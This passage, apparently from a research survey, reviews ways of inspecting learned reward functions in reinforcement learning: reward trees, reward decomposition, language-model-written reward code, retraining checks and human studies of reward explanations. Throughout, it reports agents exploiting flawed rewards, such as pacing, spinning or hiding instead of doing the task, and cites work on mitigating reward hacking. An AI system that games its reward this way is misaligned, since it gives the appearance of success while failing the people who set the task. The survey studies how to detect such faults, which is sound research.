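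However, the researchers had the true reward printed beside the tree. A pilot without the true reward could approve the altitude limit, because the feature has a name and a familiar meaning, but might have no reason to object to the value 43.3. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour* (2023), a later version of the study, also used preferences from a program instead of a pilot.

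### Trees learned from people

In one of Bewley and Lecue's experiments, 62 people compared recorded runs from four simple tasks, giving about 600 preference labels per task. The resulting reward trees trained good policies for landing a spacecraft and balancing a pendulum, but not for driving a car to a goal or crossing a maze to reach food.

The car sometimes reached the goal and sometimes drove straight ahead. The top of its tree looked right, with the highest reward for being within 1.16 units of the goal and a smaller one for being within 5.84. Further down, the tree penalised leaving a narrow corridor and, inside the corridor, rewarded facing away from the goal. The car always starts in the middle of this corridor facing right, and goals on the right are easier to reach. Most of the successful recordings therefore showed a car staying in the corridor, and the averaging formula rewarded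 staying there.

Bewley and Lecue also used the leaves to follow the car's training. By episode 50, the agent had learned to avoid the leaves with negative rewards, and from then on it mostly collected moderate rewards. Visits to the goal leaf peaked around episode 700 of 1,000 and then declined. Two late episodes ranked in the top 10% by learned reward, although in one of them the car drove straight ahead with the goal behind it. Where the agent ended up depended on what it had explored as well as on the rewards in the tree, so someone reading only the tree would probably have wrongly expected it to head for the leaf with the highest reward.

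In another experiment, one person gave feedback while the agents trained. The first spacecraft reward was high near the ground at any vertical speed, and the agent crash-landed. Bewley and Lecue then spread the same number of labels over more episodes, so the person saw more of the agent's later behaviour. The new tree penalised descending faster than 0.55, and the landings became softer.

In these cases, real people's preferences produced both good and bad trees, and the results show that a tree can help explain a failure. They are weaker evidence that reading a tree would catch the failure in advance, because Bewley and Lecue already knew what had gone wrong when they looked for the cause.

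### Trees that make soft decisions

A question about a single pixel is rarely useful, so trees of this kind need hand-made features. Kalra and Brown replaced each question with a small trainable function of the whole input x. In the simplest version, the probability of going left is

p(x) = σ(β(w·x + b))

where σ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1, w and b are learned, and β controls how sharp the decision is. Because nothing in the tree is all-or-nothing, gradient descent can train the whole tree on preferences, just as it trains a neural network.

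An input then reaches every leaf with some probability, and the reward is the average of the leaf rewards weighted by those probabilities. Suppose the root sends an input left with probability 0.6, and the left and right nodes below it send their inputs left with probabilities 0.7 and 0.9. The input reaches the four leaves, from left to right, with probabilities 0.42, 0.18, 0.36 and 0.04. If the leaf rewards are 1, 0, 0.2 and 0, the soft reward is 0.42 + 0.36 × 0.2 ≈ 0.49.

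That soft reward doesn't come from a single route through the tree, which defeats the purpose of using one. Kalra and Brown therefore also tested a hard version that uses only the most probable leaf. In this example, the hard reward is 1, about twice the soft one. An agent trained on soft rewards therefore isn't training on the rules a reader gets by following the most likely branches.

The first test was CartPole, where a cart has to balance a pole without leaving a stretch of track. The true reward is 1 if the cart is within 2.4 units of the centre and the pole is within 12 degrees of upright, and 0 otherwise. A program compared runs of a random policy, in which the pole usually falls long before the cart gets near the edge. Heatmaps of the trained tree's three decision nodes showed that their routing probabilities depended mostly on the pole's angle, with no clear boundary for the cart's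 position.

Policies trained on the hard tree still scored a perfect 200 from the normal starting position. When the cart started at the edge of the track, they averaged 7.7, compared with 172 for policies trained on the true reward. Kalra and Brown call this silent misalignment because ordinary testing doesn't reveal it. A neural network trained on the same preferences also failed, averaging 20.7. The tree made the error visible before any policy was trained, though it didn't prevent it.

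CartPole probably makes the tree's advantage in readability look larger than it is, though. This reward has only two inputs, so a single heatmap of the neural network's output over position and angle should have shown the same missing boundary.

### Where pixels make trees harder to read

Kalra and Brown's next test was a gridworld in which each cell shows a handwritten digit and the hidden reward is the digit's value. With the digits 0 to 3, three nodes were enough. They switched on one pixel at a time in a blank image to see how each node's decision changed. The root separated 1s and 2s from 0s and 3s. One node below it detected the vertical stroke of a 1, and the other distinguished a 0 from a 3 by the left curve of the 0 and the middle cusp of the 3.

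The tree for the digits 0 to 9 had four levels of decisions, with 15 nodes and 16 leaves. The researchers could see some trends but found it hard to work out exactly how it sorted the digits. The Chase tree had 17 leaves but was perfectly legible, because each of its decisions involves one named feature and one threshold, whereas each decision in the digit tree involves 784 weights, one per pixel. The number of leaves is therefore a poor measure of readability unless the decisions are simple.

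On Breakout and Beam Rider, a game about shooting enemy ships, every node in the tree contained a small convolutional network. The score was hidden. To find out what a node did, Kalra and Brown looked at the frames it was most and least likely to send left. In Beam Rider, one node gave a reward of 1 to frames where a shot seemed about to hit an enemy and 0 to frames where it had just hit. The screen flashes yellow both when a shot hits an enemy and when the player loses a life, so they concluded that the tree had confused the two.

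Policies trained on the Beam Rider trees moved to one side of the screen and stayed alive without firing. That fits the diagnosis, but policies trained on T-REX, Brown and colleagues' neural network reward, did the same. The flash explanation also relies on looking at a few extreme frames and guessing what they have in common, as people do with saliency maps. Adding a yellow flash to an ordinary frame would have tested this guess.

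The table compares the trees with neural network rewards. The digit figures are percentages of the best possible return. The Atari figures are game scores averaged over the middle half of ten training runs, because a few lucky runs distort the ordinary averages.

| Environment | Soft tree | Hard tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0 to 3 | 98.1% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Digits 0 to 9 | 97.3% | 92.9% | 97.7% |
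| Breakout | 12.8 | 16.6 | 48.9 |
| Beam Rider | 94.9 | 64.1 | 254.9 |

Some leaves in the Atari trees were unreachable, so Kalra and Brown also trained versions with a penalty that made each node use both branches. The penalty raised the soft tree's Breakout score to 29.3 but lowered its Beam Rider score to 30.2. The best tree for each game reached only 60% of the network's score in Breakout and 37% in Beam Rider. With pixel inputs, the trees became harder to read and much worse for training agents, and the more readable hard version usually did worse than the soft one.

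### Sums of named parts

A reward can also be readable because it is a sum of named parts. In a lunar landing game, for example, the parts might be a crash penalty, a landing bonus and a fuel penalty. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) uses such sums to explain an agent's individual decisions. The agent learns a separate value Q_c(s, a) for each part c. This value is the discounted total of c that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The values for an action add up to its ordinary value, so subtracting one action's values from another's, part by part, shows which parts favour which action.

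A long list of differences is hard to take in, so the explanation includes only a small set that is enough to account for the choice. Suppose firing the engine beats doing nothing by 5 on speed, 3 on distance to the pad and 1 on angle, but loses by 6 on fuel and 1 on leg contact. The disadvantages total 7, and the smallest set of advantages that outweighs them is speed and distance, which total 8. Fuel alone shows why both are needed, since the 5 for speed wouldn't outweigh it. The explanation is therefore speed and distance against fuel, and it leaves out angle and leg contact.

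The separate values are meaningful only if they are all computed for the same future behaviour. An earlier method, HRA, learns each part's value as if the agent were going to maximise that part alone. In a gridworld with cliffs, gold and treasure, an HRA agent stood directly below the treasure and kept walking into a wall until the episode ended. The values showed that it avoided the treasure because taking it ends the episode, and the value for gold was computed as if the agent would later collect the gold, which it never did. Juozapaitis and colleagues fixed this by updating every part's value using the action that is best overall, and proved that in small environments the values then converge to the correct ones.

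Even correct values can't be interpreted on their own. Raising the reward for treasure may make the agent go straight to it and collect less gold, which lowers the value for gold even though the reward for gold hasn't changed. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) nevertheless used HRA, after checking that agents in a driving task learned about as well with it as without it. That check doesn't show that the separate values match what the agent goes on to do.

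In Lunar Lander, Juozapaitis and colleagues found that shaping terms for speed and distance dominated almost every decision, even near the ground, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most. Exact potential shaping can't favor one action over another, because it adds the same amount to the value of every action in a state. So these terms weren't exact potential shaping, or the learned values were inaccurate. Exact potential shaping cancels out when actions are compared by their values, but it still changes plots of the reward itself.

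The separate values also exposed a training bug that the combined value would have hidden. Some penalties had large positive values, which should be impossible, and Juozapaitis and colleagues traced the error to the optimiser. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends separate values to actor-critic algorithms, which train a policy and a value estimate together, and uses the separate values to diagnose agents during development.

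In all this work, a programmer supplied the reward components. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) learns them instead, with one component for each named human value and a set of weights for how much each agent cares about each value. Because the components are learned, somebody has to check that each one represents the value it is named after. The weights can also be hard to determine. In a simulated route-choice task, correlations between the values made it harder to tell which of them a traveller cared about. ReCouPLe's split by stated reason has a similar weakness in its labels, since the part named after the reason is still the output of a neural network.

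### Weights on features written by a language model

The simplest readable reward is a weighted sum of named features, R = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …, where each φ is a measurement such as a distance. Someone has to choose the features, and a reader has to know each feature's units and range to compare the weights.

In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) use two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, to agree on a small set of features. Each feature is written as a Python function with a plausible range. For pandemic policy, the features might be the share of people in critical condition and the strictness of the lockdown. The program then draws random feature totals from these ranges to create imaginary trajectories, and collects preferences between pairs that differ in at most two features. It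 derives the feature weights from those preferences without running anything in the environment.

The researchers mainly compared the weighted sum with a reward function written entirely by a language model from a description of the objective. Both methods received the same description, and in this version a language model also supplied the preferences. The researchers measured how well each reward's ranking of 500 real trajectories correlated with the true ranking, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation. On an insulin-dosing task that put health risks first, the weighted sum reached 0.85 and the directly written reward 0.27. On one of the traffic tasks, they reached only 0.20 and 0.17, even with an extremely detailed description. Both traffic rewards could be read line by line, but neither was much good at distinguishing good driving from bad.

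Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also report strong results with preferences derived from the true reward, but these are less convincing. The true reward can't score imaginary trajectories, so they fitted a stand-in labeller to the true ranking of 500 trajectories and later used the same 500 for evaluation.

People could question each feature and each trade-off separately, which is the useful contribution for interpretability. No people took part in the study, so it is unknown whether they would do this well. The researchers ask whether stakeholders can reason about imaginary trajectories that may be physically impossible.

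### Rewards written as program code

Eureka, a system from 2023, has a language model write reward code from a task description and improve it using the performance of trained policies. *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (2026) objects that the resulting code lacks interpretability and compositional structure. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025), in *GRACE*, dropped the task description and recovered the code from demonstrations:

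1. A language model reads some expert runs and writes several reward functions that should score expert states above states from random runs.
2. The program picks promising functions, shows the model states that they scored badly, and asks for a corrected version. It keeps the best functions and repeats.
3. In some tasks, an agent trains on the best function, and its runs become new examples of states that should score low.

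Each function's score is the one AIRL uses to train its discriminator, so this is adversarial reward learning with a program in place of the neural network. On Hopper, a one-legged simulated robot, policies trained on the code averaged 2,143, compared with 2,028 for AIRL and 2,212 for the true reward. On Humanoid, which has far more inputs, the code did worse than AIRL (5,809 versus 6,512). Sapora and colleagues suspect that language models have trouble reasoning about long lists of numbers. In BabyAI, a set of gridworld tasks with written instructions, eight expert runs per task were often enough to match the true reward.

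One of their BabyAI listings shows how much easier it can be to find a shortcut in code. An early version of the reward function gave the full reward of 100 whenever the target object was not in view, on the assumption that the agent had picked it up. Michaud and colleagues' network had learned essentially the same rule in CoinFlipGoal, and they needed a saliency map, a guess and three edited images to find it. In the BabyAI code, the rule is a single branch with a comment explaining it. A later version gives 0 when the object is missing.

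Rules missing from the code are harder to notice. In a task where the agent has to open two doors in a set order, the language model often wrote rewards that ignored the order. In another, where the agent has to carry two balls to particular rooms, some rewards checked that it had picked up and dropped both balls but not where it had dropped them. Every line of such a program can be correct, so a reader will find the fault only by knowing what the task requires and checking whether the code covers it. Sapora and colleagues point out that one suitable counterexample is enough to fix these errors, but a person or a program has to supply it.

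Testing on held-out runs doesn't fill this gap. The rewards separated expert states from other states perfectly in every BabyAI task, but when the instruction was to open the door matching a key's colour, policies trained on the reward code succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 79% for policies trained on the true reward.

### Legible code with opaque inputs

The published reward for Hopper is about 20 lines of simple arithmetic, but its inputs are named feature 0, feature 1 and so on. Readers must find out what feature 5 measures before they can judge whether rewarding positive values of it is sensible. The language model chose these rules by comparing statistics of expert and learner states, so the code reflects which values tended to differ, without any explanation of why those differences should matter.

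The comments are also wrong. One line adds 2 × min(0, x) to the reward, where x is feature 0, and is labelled as a bonus for negative values. But if x is −1, the line adds −2, which is a penalty. A later line subtracts another 0.5, so a value of −1 lowers the reward by 2.5 in total, while a value of +1 lowers it by 2. The function therefore penalises negative values slightly more than positive ones, and the best value is 0. According to the comments, expert states are typically negative. A reader who trusted the comments would wrongly conclude that the function rewards negative values, and policies trained on GRACE's Hopper rewards did well enough that their scores would have given no reason to check.

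Reward functions written as code are also hard to apply to images. GRACE's BabyAI functions receive a grid of object and colour codes, so checking whether the target is in view is a simple lookup. Sapora and colleagues suggest letting the program call a pretrained object detector when the input is only pixels. The program's logic would remain readable, but the detector could rely on a shortcut, and finding it would again require saliency maps and edited images.

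Clear inputs and an error-free reading are not enough to predict a reward's effect, which also depends on the environment. The corridor's progress bonus is only two lines of code, and both seem to match what a designer would want. A reader would have to compare the returns of different routes to discover that the agent will pace back and forth instead of reaching the goal.

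## Inspecting the reward versus watching the policy trained on it

Researchers usually evaluate a learned reward by training a policy on it and looking at the rollouts, which Gleave and colleagues call the rollout method. Michaud and colleagues and Jenner and Gleave give several reasons for inspecting the reward directly:

- Goals are often simpler than the behaviour that achieves them, so a reward function may be easier to understand than a policy.
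- When a policy behaves badly, it is unclear whether the reward was wrong or the training failed.
- Training a policy can be expensive, which makes it slow to compare candidate rewards.
- Rollouts show behaviour in one environment, but people often learn a reward in order to use it in others.
- Inspection can reveal a fault before anyone trains a policy.

The case for watching the policy is just as strong. People care about what an agent does, and a reward matters only through its effect on that. Equivalent rewards can have very different values, so an inspector may worry about differences that don't affect behaviour. A network that takes pixels as input also has to recognise objects, and its output contains noise. Training pushes a policy towards whatever earns the most reward, and can take it to states that no inspector would think to plot. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate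 Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) gives an example from traffic control, where average speed looks like a sensible measure of traffic flow, but maximising it could lead vehicles to block the on-ramps of a highway.

### Are goals simpler than policies?

Michaud and colleagues borrow an example from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. A friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will arrive at the airport. Michaud and colleagues expect human goals to be too complicated to write down, but they claim that this complexity will stay roughly constant while agents become more capable and their policies more complex. If so, the advantage of studying rewards should grow.

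We can predict a policy's behavior from its goal if we already know the goal and trust the policy to achieve it. Someone inspecting a reward network has to infer the goal from the network, which may be much more complicated than the goal itself. In Breakout, for example, the network has to compute from four grey images whether the player has scored. Sometimes the policy is easier to understand. Tien and colleagues' Reacher arm was visibly spinning, but finding out why took plots of gradients and feature ranges.

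A learned reward may also include the means to a goal along with the goal itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves this for an environment with three states, using comparisons that reflect how promising each state is. The second state gives a reward of −1 and leads to the third, which gives a large positive reward and returns the agent to the first. If the large reward is 5 and each attempt to leave the first state succeeds half the time, a full cycle takes four steps on average and yields a total reward of 4, or 1 per step.

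Relative to the first state, the second is worth 2 and the third is worth 4. The proof shows that the best-fitting reward equals these values plus a constant. An agent trained on the values 0, 2 and 4 can collect 2 per step by staying in the second state, but only 1.5 on average by going round the cycle. It therefore stays there and incurs the penalty of 1 forever. A plot of this learned reward would look reasonable, because the numbers rise towards the positive true reward.

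The simplicity argument is therefore plausible for the goal itself but much weaker for a network that has learned the goal imperfectly. If the network has learned something close to a value function, its output depends on how to reach the goal, and the network could be as hard to understand as the policy.

### How changes in the reward affect behaviour

Suppose an agent chooses once among three options, and then the episode ends. The table shows its reward for each option, followed by the reward after a large change and after a small one.

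| | Original | Large change | Small change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 10 | 1,000 | 9.9 |
| Option B | 9.9 | 990 | 10 |
| Option C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best choice | A | A | B |

The large change adds 990 to the reward for A without affecting the choice, while the small change moves two rewards by 0.1 and reverses the choice. Plots and saliency maps would make the large change look far more important. In a real example, Michaud and colleagues' TwoGoals gridworld, the reward network's outputs changed substantially while the policy remained good.

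If the original rewards are the true ones, however, the agent loses only 0.1 by choosing B. Small errors do more harm when the agent can repeat them. Suppose that reaching a goal earns 1 and ends the episode, and that the network wrongly gives 0.02 for every step of walking in a circle. With a discount factor of 0.99, circling forever is worth 0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 2, twice as much as the goal. On a heatmap with colours running from 0 to 1, a reward of 0.02 would be almost indistinguishable from 0, but the error would be obvious from watching a policy that had learned to walk in circles.

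### Telling a bad reward from bad training

If a policy trained on a learned reward walked in circles, an observer wouldn't know whether the reward encouraged it or the agent had failed to find the goal. Ibarz and colleagues list two possible causes of poor play when a program supplies the labels: the reward network doesn't fit the data, or the agent doesn't maximise the learned reward. For human labels, they add labelling mistakes and a difference between what the people want and what the game's score measures.

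A simple check can often separate a bad reward from bad training:

1. Take the failing policy and a second policy that is known to do the task well.
2. Run both many times from the same starting states.
3. Add up the learned reward in each run and compare the averages.

If the failing policy has a higher learned return than the competent one, the reward is wrong, because it ranks worse behaviour above better behaviour. If the competent policy has the higher return, training failed to find behaviour that the reward scores higher.

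In the corridor from earlier sections, suppose an agent paces between A and B instead of walking to the goal. Under the progress bonus, pacing earns 5.26 and walking to the goal earns 3.52, so the problem is in the reward. Under the distance-shaped reward, pacing earns 3 and walking to the goal earns 3.81, so the problem is in the training. Tien and colleagues made the same comparison on Reacher, where the spinning policy had a return of 45.0 under the learned reward and the successful policy had 3.4.

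The check needs a competent policy for comparison because learned returns have no natural scale. A return of 45.0 could be close to the maximum or far below it. Tien and colleagues got their competent policy by training on the true reward, which is possible only in a test setting. Elsewhere, human demonstrations or a hand-written controller could provide the comparison. Their behavior doesn't have to be optimal, as long as it is clearly better than the failing policy's.

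Potential shaping affects a comparison of rewards at individual steps, but it doesn't affect the check as long as both policies start from the same states and no time limit cuts the runs short.

Neither result rules out a second fault. If the competent policy scores higher, some other bad behaviour might score higher still, and a better training algorithm might find it. Training may also have missed the best policy for the reward, even when the failing policy scores higher than the competent one. The check also doesn't show which feature caused the network's error, so finding it still requires inspection.

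If the true reward is available, researchers can also repeat the training with it. Luo and colleagues did this for their drawer task, using the same starting policy, algorithm and amount of training. Wrong-drawer failures rose by 10.9 percentage points with Robometer but by only 1.6 with the simulator's record of task completion, which is good evidence that Robometer's reward caused the failures. The success rate alone would not have revealed the problem, because it rose in both cases.

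### Training new agents on a finished reward

In Christiano and colleagues' method, the reward network and the policy train together, so training ends with a policy to watch. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, call this policy the sampler, because its behaviour supplies the clips for comparison. They froze the finished reward and used it to train new agents, called relearners, from scratch. They argue that if the sampler behaves well but the relearners don't, the method has learned a policy rather than a reward. The difference matters to anyone who wants to reuse the reward with a better algorithm or a different type of agent.

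Their main experiment used Half Cheetah, with 2,000 comparisons of 50-step clips labelled by a program. They varied the sampler's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps but kept the number of comparisons the same. For each amount of training, they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each reward. Training the sampler for longer improved it but made the new agents worse.

McKinney and colleagues hypothesise, in line with the results, that a well-trained sampler produces mostly good clips, while a new agent starts out behaving badly and so needs accurate rewards in the situations that such a sampler avoids. The comparisons were concentrated on high-reward behaviour when the sampler had trained for 8 million steps, but covered the range from bad to good more evenly when it had trained for 1 million. In a simple 10 by 10 gridworld, extra sampler training didn't noticeably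 harm the new agents, although the EPIC distance between the learned and true rewards began to rise after 400,000 steps.

A second gridworld shows more directly what can go wrong. A wall with a two-cell gap divides a 20 by 20 grid into an inside and an outside room, and the agent earns reward for staying inside. The sampler stayed inside, so there were few comparisons of behaviour outside. A single reward network sometimes gave high rewards to outside cells for no good reason. Some new agents did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with true returns near zero.

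Averaging the outputs of five reward networks reduced these false rewards, and every new agent then did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers performed about equally well with one network or five, so someone watching only them would have missed the improvement. A heatmap of the whole grid showed the false rewards clearly, but inspection works this well here only because one picture covers every state.

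Gleave and colleagues found a similar gap with AIRL in their maze. They trained new policies in the original maze and in a version with the wall moved. The table shows average true returns, where values closer to zero are better.

| Source of the reward | Policy trained alongside it | New policy, original maze | New policy, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | – | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Preferences | – | −5.57 | −5.04 |
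| AIRL, state only | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The policies trained alongside the AIRL rewards looked almost perfect, but new policies trained on those rewards did badly even in the original maze. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable on the transitions the original policy took, but not on those a new policy takes while learning.

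Anyone evaluating a reward by watching a policy should therefore train several new agents on it. If the new agents fail, the original policy can serve as the competent policy in the check above, provided someone has confirmed that it does the task well. McKinney and colleagues caution that their environments and true rewards were simple, and that training the sampler less or averaging several networks may not help in harder tasks.

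### Cost, new environments and timing

Retraining takes a lot of compute. McKinney and colleagues trained 50 new agents for each amount of sampler training in Half Cheetah. But anyone who intends to use a reward has to train a policy on it anyway, and watching that policy takes little extra effort. Retraining is a greater burden when there are many candidate rewards to compare. Inspection also takes work, since someone has to choose the plots, edit the inputs and interpret the results.

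Rollouts also depend on how the researchers trained the policy. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that results may change with the algorithm, the policy network or the amount of computation. If people judge both the training clips and the final rollouts, they may make the same mistakes both times. For example, judges who misread depth in Christiano and colleagues' robot-hand videos could have approved the resulting policy because they misread depth again. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) adds that designers who keep adjusting a reward after watching rollouts can end up tailoring it to one algorithm or one version of the environment.

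One weakness of rollouts is that they test the reward in only one environment. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, so its rollouts look perfect. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's least favourite. Reading the three rewards would reveal the mistake. Jenner and Gleave point out that it is often hard to specify all the environments in which a reward should work, and usually infeasible to train a policy in each one.

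But an inspection that covers only familiar states, such as a reward curve along an expert's run, has the same weakness. Gleave and colleagues note that any black-box test of a reward, including the rollout method, gives information only about the transitions it visits.

Inspecting the reward before training is more valuable when the training itself could cause damage, for instance on a physical robot. If the policy can train in a simulator, people can watch it there before it acts in the real world.

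### Methods between inspection and training

One compromise is to use the learned reward to rank whole trajectories or policies, without training anything on it. Muslimani and colleagues' Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how well this ranking agrees with a person's. Without ties, it is

(P − Q) / (P + Q)

where P is the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree and Q the number on which they disagree.

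In their example, a reward function gives 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The reward function therefore ranks it above staying parked, but most people would probably choose to stay parked. The two rankings of these four options agree on five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6 ≈ 0.67. Someone reading the three rewards would find them in the right order, because the fault appears only when the comparison includes a policy that takes risks.

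Potential shaping doesn't change the coefficient if the trajectories have the same starting states and the task never ends. Computing it requires a person's ranking of the trajectories, but not the true reward. In Muslimani and colleagues' gridworld, scores based on 12 trajectories correlated strongly with scores based on 1,200.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used this measure to evaluate rewards built from features written by a language model, because training policies took too much computation. They also argue that it tests how a reward ranks all trajectories, whereas a trained policy shows only the ones the reward ranks highest. But those trajectories matter most once an agent starts maximising the reward. The Reacher reward ranked 96.6% of test pairs correctly, yet the arm trained on it still learned to spin. A useful set of trajectories therefore has to include some from agents trained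 on rewards, as Muslimani and colleagues' set did.

Luo and colleagues' check before training, described earlier, comes from a formula for training that rewards the policy but penalises it for moving away from its starting behaviour. If β is the strength of that penalty, the best policy produces an outcome c with probability

p_new(c) = p_old(c) × E[exp(r/β) | c] / E[exp(r/β)]

where r is a run's learned reward and both averages are over the starting policy's runs. When β is large, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the overall average.

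In the drawer task, the starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of runs and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Robometer's average scores were 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer runs and 0.32 overall, so the other failures averaged about 0.18. If every run scored the average for its outcome and β were 1, the formula would raise successes to 23.2% of runs and wrong-drawer runs to 18.4%. Wrong-drawer runs would also become more common because they score almost as high as successes and well above the other failures.

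Checking a reward this way took 120 to 512 runs, while training one policy took 5,040. It was also more informative than the usual accuracy test. In a simpler version of the drawer experiment, the change in wrong-drawer failures had a correlation of 0.80 with the gap between the wrong-drawer average and the overall average, but only 0.10 with how well the reward separated successes from wrong-drawer runs.

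The method in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* alternates between training a policy and correcting the reward. It first trains a policy on a reward written by a person. People then compare this policy's runs with those of a reference policy, which can be mediocre. From their preferences, a neural network learns a correction g, which is added to the original reward before the next round. The training loss keeps g close to zero on pairs of runs that the original reward ranks correctly. On the other pairs, it keeps g close to zero only for the preferred run, so the correction mostly lowers the reward for the worse one. On a set of tasks designed to show reward hacking, the method needed far fewer preferences than learning a reward from scratch.

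Because g is separate from the original reward, someone could plot it alone to see which transitions the original had overvalued. Watching the trained policy would reveal the loophole, and the plot would help locate its cause. But g comes from comparisons of whole runs, so it may include potential-based shaping that makes the plot harder to read.

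## Whether reward explanations help people find and fix errors

Researchers can measure four separate benefits of explaining a reward to someone. The person may become better at:

- predicting how the reward scores a new case, or how an agent trained on it will behave
- stating what the reward values
- giving feedback that corrects the reward
- noticing that the reward is wrong

The corridor's progress bonus shows why predicting a reward, noticing its faults and correcting them need separate tests. A reader could predict the reward for every step and correctly describe it as a bonus for moving towards the goal, yet not notice that the agent will pace back and forth. Someone can also help correct the reward without noticing the fault or even looking at the reward, by watching two recordings and preferring the direct walk to the pacing. Wehner and colleagues used a neural network in place of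 a human reader and tested only prediction.

### Measures of human understanding

Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, proposed a common way to compare explanations. They had in mind a robot that is learning a person's goals, where the person can teach more efficiently after seeing what the robot has learned so far. They considered only linear rewards, which are weighted sums of features, and divided the explanations into two categories:

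| Category | Technique | What the person sees |
|---|---|---|
| Feature space | Direct reward | Every feature and its weight |
| Feature space | Feature subset | Only some features, such as the most important ones |
| Feature space | Abstraction | A few broader concepts that combine several features |
| Policy space | Trajectories | The best and worst runs under the reward |
| Policy space | Policy summary | Short clips from states where a wrong action would cost the most |
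| Policy space | Reward decomposition | What each part of the reward contributes to the value of an action |

They also proposed four tests of understanding. In the first, people describe in their own words how the robot makes decisions. In the second, they pick the relevant features from a list that includes irrelevant ones, and give each a weight. The score for both tests is the number of features and pairwise rankings that the person's answer shares with the robot's reward, divided by the number of distinct features and rankings in the answer and the reward combined.

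Suppose the robot's reward function gives the most weight to speed, then safety, then battery life. That makes three features and three pairwise rankings. A person answers speed, safety and quietness, in that order. The two lists have three items in common (speed, safety and the ranking of speed above safety) out of nine distinct items, so the score is 3/9 ≈ 0.33.

The other two tests concern behaviour. People choose the best of several trajectories, and the score is the proportion they get right. They also demonstrate what they think is the best behaviour, which earns

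1 − (R* − R_H) / R*

where R* is the return of the best trajectory and R_H is the return of the person's demonstration.

The first two tests measure how well people can state what the robot is rewarded for, and the last two measure how well they can predict what scores higher under that reward. None measures whether people notice errors in the reward. The correct answers come from the robot's own reward, so a person can get full marks even when that reward is badly wrong.

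The demonstration score also depends on which equivalent reward the researchers use. In the corridor, a walk with one detour scores 0.81 under the original reward and 0.96 under the distance-shaped one.

Sanneman and Shah expected the best type of explanation to depend on the setting, and described four sources of complexity: a reward with many features, individual features that are hard to interpret, an environment with a large or continuous set of states and actions, and other work the person has to do while reading the explanation. They predicted that feature-space explanations would work better when the reward, features and environment were simple, and policy-space explanations when they were complex.

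*Transparent Value Alignment* (Sanneman, 2023) reports an experiment with people that supported the split between features and behaviour. In a statistical analysis of their answers, four measures of how well a person's reward matches an agent's reflected two underlying components, one for features and weights and the other for policies. A study that uses only one kind of test therefore captures only part of what people have understood.

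### Complete explanations and workload

Sanneman and Shah went on to compare a broad range of explanations in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022). They varied the number of features in the reward and tested how well people understood it. Rewards with more features led to poorer understanding and a higher workload.

Showing people the reward directly worked well regardless of how many features the reward had. In the complex cases, abstractions helped people understand the reward better than every other method except showing it directly. Participants also had a lower workload and gave better ratings with abstractions, while they had a higher workload with full or nearly full information.

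The two most successful approaches both describe features, so the results do not support the prediction that showing behaviour works better for complex rewards, at least when complexity means more features. But direct information requires a readable list of features and weights, which a reward network that takes pixels as input does not have. These results are therefore more relevant to the readable reward models described earlier than to most deep networks.

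Someone also has to choose the abstractions, and Sanneman's later experiments showed that they have to suit the task and the user. The experiments varied how many tasks people did at once and how many agents were involved. The results again suggested a trade-off between complete information and workload.

Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, generated abstractions automatically. Their method sorts cases into groups so as to maximise

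I(Y; Z) − β I(X; Z)

where X is a case's features, Y is its reward and Z is the group it belongs to. I measures shared information in bits. The first term favours groups that predict the reward well, and the second penalises detail, with β controlling how heavily.

Suppose a map has four equally common types of terrain, worth 10, 9, 1 and 0. Telling all four apart takes 2 bits. Merging them into "good" terrain worth 9.5 and "bad" terrain worth 0.5 takes 1 bit, and the average error in the reward is 0.5.

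Sanneman and colleagues tested reward explanations in a grid-navigation task and a task of collecting coloured samples. More complex explanations were associated with higher workload in both tasks. Larger errors were associated with poorer understanding of the features in both tasks, but with poorer understanding of the policy only in the grid task. The colour task used more complicated pictures, which may explain the difference.

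This way of simplifying a reward could easily hide a fault, because it merges cases with similar rewards. In an example from the previous section, a network wrongly gave 0.02 for each step of walking in a circle, and the agent circled forever instead of reaching a goal worth 1. An abstraction would probably group 0.02 with 0. It would lower the reader's workload and predict almost every reward accurately, but the reader could no longer see why the agent circles.

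### Predicting behaviour from examples

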